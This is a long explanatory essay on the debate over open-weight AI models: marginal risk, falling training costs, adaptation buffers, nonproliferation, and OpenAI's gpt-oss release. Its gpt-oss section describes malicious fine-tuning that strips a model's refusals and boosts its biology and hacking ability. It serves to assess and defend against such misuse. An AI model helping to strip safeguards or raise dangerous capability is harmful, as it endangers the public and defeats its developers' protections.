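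Kapoor and colleagues also did two analyses of their own, the first on software that finds security flaws. They showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code containing a recently discovered flaw, and both models identified it. A provider can't easily tell whether someone asking about such code wants to repair it or attack it, so monitoring may not stop the attacker. Both attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk at the time, but they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance.

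In their other analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight models had added considerable risk of people making sexual images of real people without consent. Users could fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person, and others could then use that version with much less skill than Photoshop required. But some of these models already ran on an iPhone, so it was too late to stop them spreading. The researchers thought it was more practical to act against websites that distributed the images or the fine-tuned models.

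The best-documented harm therefore fell largely outside the extreme risks on which Seger and colleagues had based their revised case. Advocates had given up some of their strongest evidence by focusing on biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where they had to rely more on predictions.

Seger and colleagues disagreed with Kapoor and colleagues partly because they were preparing for future models, while Kapoor and colleagues were mostly judging evidence about existing ones. The two groups also disagreed about what to do before the evidence was clear. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to consider further intervention once researchers had reduced the uncertainty and shown that the added risk was significant. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the danger before publishing a model, because nobody could undo the decision afterwards.

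Waiting for evidence of actual harm would be a serious mistake if the first harmful model caused a catastrophe. But researchers can test a model before anyone uses it in an attack, and a general fear about future capabilities would justify withholding almost any model. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete method for deciding whether to publish a model, because it did not weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody had yet imagined.

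### How small risks add up

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. A developer might compare it with the best open-weight models already available, as OpenAI did in 2025. Each release then raises the next baseline, and an advocate of structured access can reply that a series of small increases may add up to a large one.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 people attempt a certain attack each year, and 10 succeed with only search engines and textbooks. Five developers then publish models one after another, and each model increases the number of successes by about 30%.

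| Invented release | Successful attacks per year | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 22 | 5 | 12 |
| Fourth | 29 | 7 | 19 |
| Fifth | 37 | 8 | 27 |

If a regulator objected only when a release added more than 10 successful attacks, it would approve all five, and the annual number would almost quadruple.

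Seger and colleagues had declined to make their rule depend on the frontier. That choice supplied one premise for this reply, that a dangerous capability does not become harmless because other models already have it. Kapoor and colleagues supplied another by allowing researchers to compare a release with situations other than the present one, such as a more restricted release of the same model. Their framework therefore allows a comparison with a world in which developers had published none of the five models.

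Both calculations can be correct because they concern different decisions. The fifth developer can prevent only 8 attacks a year by withholding its model, since people already have the other four. A government that could have set a rule for all five developers might have prevented 27. Shevlane and Dafoe had drawn a similar distinction between one publication and a rule for the whole field.

The total may also overstate the effect of openness. If 15 of the 27 additional attacks would have happened anyway using closed models, publication is responsible for only 12. Defences may improve between releases, and the benefits of openness add up too. Most importantly, each release has to add some risk. If attackers fail because they can't obtain materials or do the laboratory work, five models that give them better information may add almost nothing. The reply shows why a regulator should track the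 total, but it doesn't remove the need for the evidence Kapoor and colleagues requested.

### The American government's conclusion

The American government had to assess this dispute by July 2024, because a presidential order had asked the Department of Commerce for a report on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), wrote the report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) appeared in the same month as Llama 3.1 405B.

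NTIA considered restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, or simply accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring, advising the government not to restrict the weights "at this time" but to collect evidence and maintain the ability to respond quickly to specific risks. NTIA limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

NTIA used a marginal-risk analysis, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But the agency did not claim to have measured the risk. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its warning that measuring the risk would be extremely difficult even if people could perfectly predict what future models could do. NTIA also said it could offer little insight into those models.

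The critics had persuaded NTIA to judge openness by what it added to existing risks, and to leave existing models unrestricted. This didn't refute Seger and colleagues, who had not claimed that existing models were too dangerous to publish. Their claim about later models remained unsettled. NTIA's plan would work only if testers recognised a dangerous model before its developer published it, because the government could not recall a published model and could only restrict later ones.

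The evidence had not improved much by December 2024, when Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) complained in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that experts still relied largely on theoretical risks and benefits. Bucknall, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had also been one of Seger's co-authors. The three warned that loose access could spread dangerous models permanently, while tight access could concentrate power and delay safety research. They wanted testers to examine how a model's dangerous capabilities changed with the kind of access, and developers to commit to offering only the kinds of access they had judged low-risk.

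## The case for lead time

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back highly capable models at first, but did not say how long this could last. From late 2023, other researchers argued that it could not last indefinitely. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so other developers will eventually be able to build a similar one, whatever the first developer does with its weights. Access controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it, and their value lies in the time they give people to prepare.

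OpenAI had hoped to gain some time this way when it withheld GPT-2. In the new argument, advocates also explained why the time would run out and what society should do before then.

### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, traced the falling cost of training to cheaper hardware and better methods. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar's worth of AI chips could do doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to classify images with 93% accuracy halved every nine months. Training a classifier to that accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

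The two trends fit into one formula. If a developer spends i dollars, the hardware turns the money into a number of calculations, f_h(i), and the training method turns those calculations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions rise over time, the price of any given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget, including the largest, also buys a better model than before, which is the performance effect.

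Suppose that a large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed training budget, and that a model gains some dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. The large company reaches that level first. A few years later the smaller company can afford a model with the same ability, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company has a much better model, so it is still ahead.

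This pattern gives society some warning, because dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in a few large companies, which governments can identify and question. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of such a capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period", and they argue that the success of any protective measures depends on how long it lasts. Publishing the weights ends the period at once, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues therefore wanted developers to share the weights of advanced models only with responsible researchers, through structured access.

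The example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4, about twenty times the cost of GPT-3, and leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods. The third overstates that advantage, because followers can also download or steal a model.

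A lead is worth less when better performance stops being useful. Software could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a company that improves on this gains almost nothing over its rivals. If better models similarly stop being more useful for some form of attack, defenders can't count on a better model to protect them from it.

The critical period may also be shorter than the cost of training suggests. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after it has released the model widely. Some potentially dangerous models were also never expensive to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

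### What society could do with the time

The next year, Heim and four other researchers wrote about how to prepare. Their paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3. A rule for every developer above a fixed level of capability would cover more developers each year, and might one day include private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues thought this would be impractical and undesirable.

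Some advocates of structured access distinguish measures that change what AI models can do, or who can use them, from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread. Structured access belongs to the first group. They call the second group adaptation, as in climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt the last three stages through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

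One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance makes an attempt less likely, for instance through international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding. Defenders might use AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software, and organisations might warn one another about attacks they have seen. Remedy limits the damage after the power goes out, through backup generators at hospitals, engineers who have practised restarting the grid, and compensation for victims. These measures help whether the terrorists used a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

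To adapt, society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works, then start again as models change. Bernardi and colleagues recommended staged release of the most advanced models to give society more time for this. They also thought adaptation would allow more openness, since a society that can withstand misuse has less reason to restrict models.

A delay protects society only if people use it, and how well they would use it is uncertain. Bernardi and colleagues give the hopeful example of DARPA and ARPA-H, two American government research agencies that invested in protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws became widely available. But they also note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood. They offer their measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work.

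### Nonproliferation after DeepSeek-R1

In the three months after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, two publications proposed very different ways of dealing with AI that terrorists could misuse.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for stopping a weapon from spreading. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They wanted to control chips, weights and access to models so that terrorists and small hostile states could not get AI that could help them make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure.

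Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that recorded who received each chip, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owners said they were. A chip can work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and can shut down if it has left the permitted country. It could also stop working unless its authorisation was regularly renewed.

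Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that developers protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but did not think companies could realistically keep out a superpower's spies. They considered publication a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it would let anyone get the weights. They wanted an international agreement not to release models above certain levels of capability, such as the ability of an expert virologist. For models offered as a service, they proposed filters, checks on customers' identities, and special permission for scientists who need dangerous knowledge.

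This plan deals with a problem that Shevlane had left open, which is that a capable developer in another country could still publish its models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has its own reasons to keep such models from terrorists, and that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-interest. But the precedents are imperfect, because a state gains little by letting terrorists obtain uranium, whereas it gains users and influence around the world when its companies publish strong AI models.

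In April 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the plan would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom. She agreed that AI might make catastrophic attacks much easier, that terrorists would attempt them, and that society was not ready. But she disagreed that the right response was to prevent the spread of misusable models indefinitely, which is what she understood Hendrycks and colleagues to be proposing.

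Her objection starts from the distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so governments can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous projects. But any earlier model keeps getting cheaper to match. A government that wants to stop novices from making smallpox has to restrict that ability wherever it appears, and more people can afford it each year.

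Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons worked this way, with each advance reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

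Toner thought that export controls on chips could limit how many organisations built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but could not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner also disagreed with supporters of open models who thought this settled the argument. She argued that if AI will make catastrophic attacks easier and nobody can stop it from spreading, society needs another form of protection. She proposed using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

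The buffer can begin before any model has the capability, if researchers see it coming. It ends when people who might misuse the capability can easily get it. In between, governments and companies can prepare, with or without AI. Toner's examples include helping infrastructure operators rethink their security and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic, although she stressed she was not an expert in either field.

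Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end. Toner thought it valuable that openly available equivalents usually came out months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting better, which makes it start earlier. Toner welcomed uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

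Structured access mainly affects when the buffer ends. An early, specific warning could help just as much, but only if people believe it and act on it.

Toner did not promise that this would be enough. If AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doubted that society would cope. Even a single threat might leave too little time. She also worried that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Z.ai's rapid progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests this is possible. GLM-5.2 was already free to download, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried something similar.

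Her argument also leaves out the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Society has long adapted to tools that criminals misuse, but it has never dealt with machines more capable than people. Toner thought some advocates of nonproliferation were more worried about this danger and talked about terrorists because it sounded more respectable. When she pressed them, many turned out to want a delay of a year or two, which was close to her own position.

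One reader of Toner's essay feared that attack might be so much easier than defence that no buffer would be long enough, and described how easily an intruder could contaminate a city's water supply. Another replied that if society is already this vulnerable and such attacks are rare, the main limit may be how few people want to commit them. That is somewhat reassuring, but AI could still increase the risk if a few people want to cause mass harm and lack only the ability.

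Pilz and colleagues had raised the same problem. Even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. They thought governments might have to restrict the development and spread of capabilities that so strongly favoured attackers. If no defence will ever be ready, a delay only postpones the harm, and the lasting controls that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted become more attractive despite their drawbacks. Toner's dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues therefore depends partly on whether a workable defence exists, and the answer may differ between software and disease.

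### How long the wait could be

The falling cost of training allows a rough calculation of how long a capability stays out of reach. Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability costs C to train at first, and that the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, the cost is C/gᵗ. Someone with a budget of B can afford to train such a model after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that costs $100 million and a group with $1 million to spend. If the cost falls to a third each year, it goes from $100 million to $33 million, $11 million, $3.7 million and $1.2 million, and reaches $1 million after 4.2 years. If it falls to a sixth each year, the wait is 2.6 years. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets and rates. The amounts are illustrative.

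| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The value of g is very uncertain. Most researchers measure only the part that comes from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which an innovation reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates of the yearly gain. Epoch AI found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Amodei guessed about 4, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated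 about 3.

*The Price of Progress* also reports that the price of a given level of performance on several tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That is the price of using a model, which competition between companies also affects, so it should not stand in for the cost of training in the formula.

Cheaper chips also belong in the formula. If the computation a dollar buys still doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues found for the period up to 2021, hardware alone cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Combined with a factor of 3 from better methods, this makes g about 4.2 and shortens the wait for the group with $1 million to 3.2 years.

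Some estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones whose abilities they matched using less computation. The yearly reductions ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of about 10, but the researchers had little data and called the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, tracks the least computation any model had needed to reach each of several test scores. The figure of 60 is an average in which the researcher weighted the scores by his or her own judgement. In the online discussion, the researcher preferred the median because unusual models distort it less.

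Even the lower estimates of g may be too high for a small group. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits depend on the scale of training. If so, someone with $1 million would have gained less from them than a large company did, and would have to wait longer than an average g suggests.

MIRI's approach is closer to what the calculation requires because it estimates how soon others can match a capability that already exists, but its answer is among the least certain. Values of g between 3 and 10 seem more plausible for planning. They would put the wait for a group with $1 million at two to four years, but a cautious government should allow for little more than one year. The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts, which lengthen the wait, though distillation could shorten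 it.

The same formula shows why Toner doubted that nonproliferation could last. If chip controls cut the budget a terrorist group can use by nine-tenths, they add 2.1 years to the wait when g is 3 and 1.3 years when g is 6. To keep the capability out of reach permanently, the authorities would have to reduce the budget again every year. If they began by monitoring training runs that cost $100 million, after five years they would have to monitor runs costing about $410,000 when g is 3, or $13,000 when g is 6. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, similarly concludes that regulation based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

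### When someone publishes an equivalent

These waits apply to people who have to train their own model. If a developer publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, everyone else can skip the training, and the wait is only as long as the lag between the closed model and the published one. An attacker has to wait for whichever comes first. The buffer is therefore long enough only if

W + min(T, L) > D

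where W is the warning time before the first model has the capability, T is the wait until an attacker can afford to train an equivalent, L is the lag until someone publishes one, and D is the time that defenders need, counted from the warning. The numbers below are again illustrative, and assume that defenders need three years.

| Case | Warning | Shorter wait | Buffer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
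| Nobody publishes, g = 3 | 0.5 years | 4.2 years | 4.7 years | Long enough |
| Nobody publishes, g = 6 | 0.5 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years | Barely long enough |
| Someone publishes after six months | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | Two years too short |
| The same, with an earlier forecast | 3.0 years | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | Long enough |

In the third case, whether g is 3 or 6 makes no difference to the attacker. Training cost still matters indirectly, because cheaper training lets more developers build and publish an equivalent model.

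The calculation also shows how much time one company gains by keeping its weights private. If the company that first develops a capability publishes its model, the lag is zero. If it doesn't, the lag lasts until another developer publishes an equivalent. The company can't extend that lag by guarding its weights better. The lag grows only if other developers delay publishing, either voluntarily or because governments require it.

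With open-weight models only months behind, a defence that takes years has to begin well before the capability appears in any model.

### What governments would have to do

The sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan start from a lag of months in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Kapoor had led the earlier work on marginal risk. The two were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies could release.

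Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, and avoids the normal democratic process. They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features. A ban on publishing weights would have at least the first two, since it would restrict developers and their users to prevent what a few criminals might do later.

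Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The basic techniques are well known, and adversaries can match the best models within months. To enforce nonproliferation anyway, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to closed ones, and their demands would grow as models improved. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of nonproliferation to state their limits, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or stop AI researchers from moving abroad.

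The American government has tried to restrict digital technology before. It limited exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and later administrations undid most of the restrictions. Encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. This shows that controls have drawbacks. But encryption mostly protects its users, while the capabilities that worry Toner and Hendrycks could kill people who never chose to use them.

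Kapoor and Narayanan accept some forms of delay. They say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if done well, and that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They disagree with advocates of lead time mostly about priorities. If nonproliferation can gain only a few months, they want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also warn that a country relying on restrictions alone would be in serious trouble if a breakthrough suddenly made powerful models cheap to train.

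They admit that the American government has done little to build resilience. Doing so would require new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a problem for Toner's proposal as well as theirs, because a government too slow to protect hospitals and power grids in three years won't manage it in six months, even if companies guard their weights carefully.

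No one knows in advance how much time a society needs, either. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how exposed a society is to harm from AI, how well it could respond to an emergency, and what it has done to make lasting changes. These measurements could show whether a country is using its lead time.

Access controls can slow the preparations, because defenders may need the same models as attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that open weights let defenders build local protections and depend less on a central provider. This lowers the overall risk if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access to better models. In the formula, keeping a model closed may increase both L and D, and helps only if L increases more.

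Under the framework, the same model could be safe enough to publish in a well-prepared society and too dangerous to publish in a poorly prepared one. But developers can't confine published weights to the countries that are ready for them.

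## Monitoring, withdrawal and testing reserved for catastrophic capabilities

In 2025 and 2026, advocates narrowed the case for structured access again. They welcomed open weights for most models and wanted to keep control only of those that could help someone cause a catastrophe. They argued that a company can watch how people use a model on its own servers and cut off their access, but can do neither once it has published the weights. This remains true however short a closed model's lead becomes.

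Shevlane had already listed monitoring and the ability to withdraw access among the advantages of a hosted model. The newer argument also depended on a test that separates the few dangerous models from the rest. OpenAI described one in detail in August 2025, when it published its own model weights.

### OpenAI publishes weights again

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched the company's closed model o4-mini on reasoning tests. It runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

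OpenAI said that open models would help organisations with small budgets and let customers run AI on their own machines. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) reported that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology private. OpenAI continued to offer its strongest models only as a service.

The gpt-oss models write far better than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld in 2019, and they are no easier to control once downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. OpenAI had raised the level of harm it thought would justify keeping a model private.

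OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model it launched as a service in July 2025, as High in biology. Within three weeks, it also published the weights of a model that it judged to be below High.

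### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, but users can remove those refusals after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

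The researchers imagined an attacker who knows how to train models, can collect specialised data, and has more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker falls within Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" and gains most from published weights. The researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and found that it kept its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with practice in searching the web, and separately in cybersecurity.

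The comparison models were the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did worse than o3 was presumably below High too.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
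| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with experts' own unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

Fine-tuning raised some biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model exceeded the expert benchmark for long written answers but remained below it at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web search.

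Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, within what chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model failed every task without hints. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably be noticed.

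The researchers also examined whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data could make open weights safer. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. Gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. Stricter filtering might work better, but there was no sign that this attempt had made the model less capable.

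Wallace and colleagues describe their estimate of marginal risk as noisy. Most of their biology questions were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, so a score can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training dataset was fairly small and an attacker with better software around the model might have got more out of it. But they fine-tuned only gpt-oss, which favored it in the comparison with other open-weight models. Those models would presumably have done better with the same fine-tuning, so gpt-oss is less likely to have been far ahead of them.

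OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations, which had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it had removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

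METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. The omission matters because o3, the model gpt-oss was compared against, was close to the threshold. It had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in protocols. Without the criteria, outsiders can't check how far o3 was from being dangerous, even though they can check that gpt-oss scored below it on most tests.

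### OpenAI's decision rule

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both, and said these findings contributed to its decision to publish the model.

The first question is whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. The second is about marginal risk, so the answer depends on what other developers have already published. Wallace and colleagues treated this comparison as more important than OpenAI had in earlier releases because nobody can correct a model after publishing its weights.

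Answering "no" to the second question required judgement. On most tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But gpt-oss was clearly ahead on problems involving experts' unpublished protocols, even before the malicious fine-tuning. That test may be especially informative, since the models could not have found the answers online. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to biological capability, but did not consider the advance significant.

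The answers to the two questions can also conflict. If another developer has already published a model above High, OpenAI would add little risk by publishing an equally capable one, but that model would still exceed the fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could make open-weight models dangerous even if each release adds only a little risk. They therefore want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, but they don't say which should prevail when the two conflict.

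OpenAI avoided this conflict in 2025 because it judged gpt-oss to be below its High capability threshold. By July 2026, Moonshot was comparing Kimi K3 with closed models about a year newer than ChatGPT Agent. General benchmark scores don't measure how much K3 would help a novice produce a pathogen. But if K3 exceeds the threshold, a developer deciding whether to publish a similar model has to choose between applying a limit that others have already crossed and comparing the model with those already released, a test it would easily pass.

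### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley and, according to Axios, prompted the technology industry to campaign for open weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two leading American laboratories as allies against open weights. Two days later, other companies published an open letter.

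About two dozen organisations signed at first, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Mistral, according to AI News (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory to decline. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who showed that software could advance without a company controlling it. The signatories expect AI to benefit the United States most if it spreads through factories, hospitals, farms and schools. Open weights would let these organisations use a cheap, specialised model for ordinary work and pay for the best one only when they needed it. Companies could also keep their data, adapt a model to their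 needs, and avoid depending on one supplier.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In their view, open weights let more people examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards.

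The comparison with open-source software is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them, because people who want dangerous advice have no reason to install a safer version of a model. But the signatories' point about defence doesn't depend on fixes, and Hugging Face's experience after the July break-in supports it.

They asked the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, give researchers and new companies more access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

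### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He denied that the company wanted to ban open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses and researchers.

He also argued that banning American businesses from using them would achieve little. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so this danger did not depend on anyone publishing weights. His second worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning that they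 would not reliably act as people intended. He thought open-weight models might pose more of this second kind of risk than closed ones because they are hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But the ban would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses that would obey it.

Amodei proposed three measures instead.

The first was to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He argued that China can't make enough chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States.

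The second was to stop industrial-scale distillation. He thought distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not past them, because it takes much less computation than training from scratch. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites critics who reply that export controls mainly encourage China to develop its own chips and that distillation is a useful and legitimate technique.

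These two measures would apply whether or not a particular model was dangerous. They would lengthen the lag between closed models and their open-weight equivalents, so they support the argument for lead time more than the argument for control above a threshold.

The third measure was mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models from universities and new companies would be exempt. Amodei wanted to use the results to determine whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce it. He thought new training methods, including some Anthropic had studied with the company AE Studio, might make open-weight models safer.

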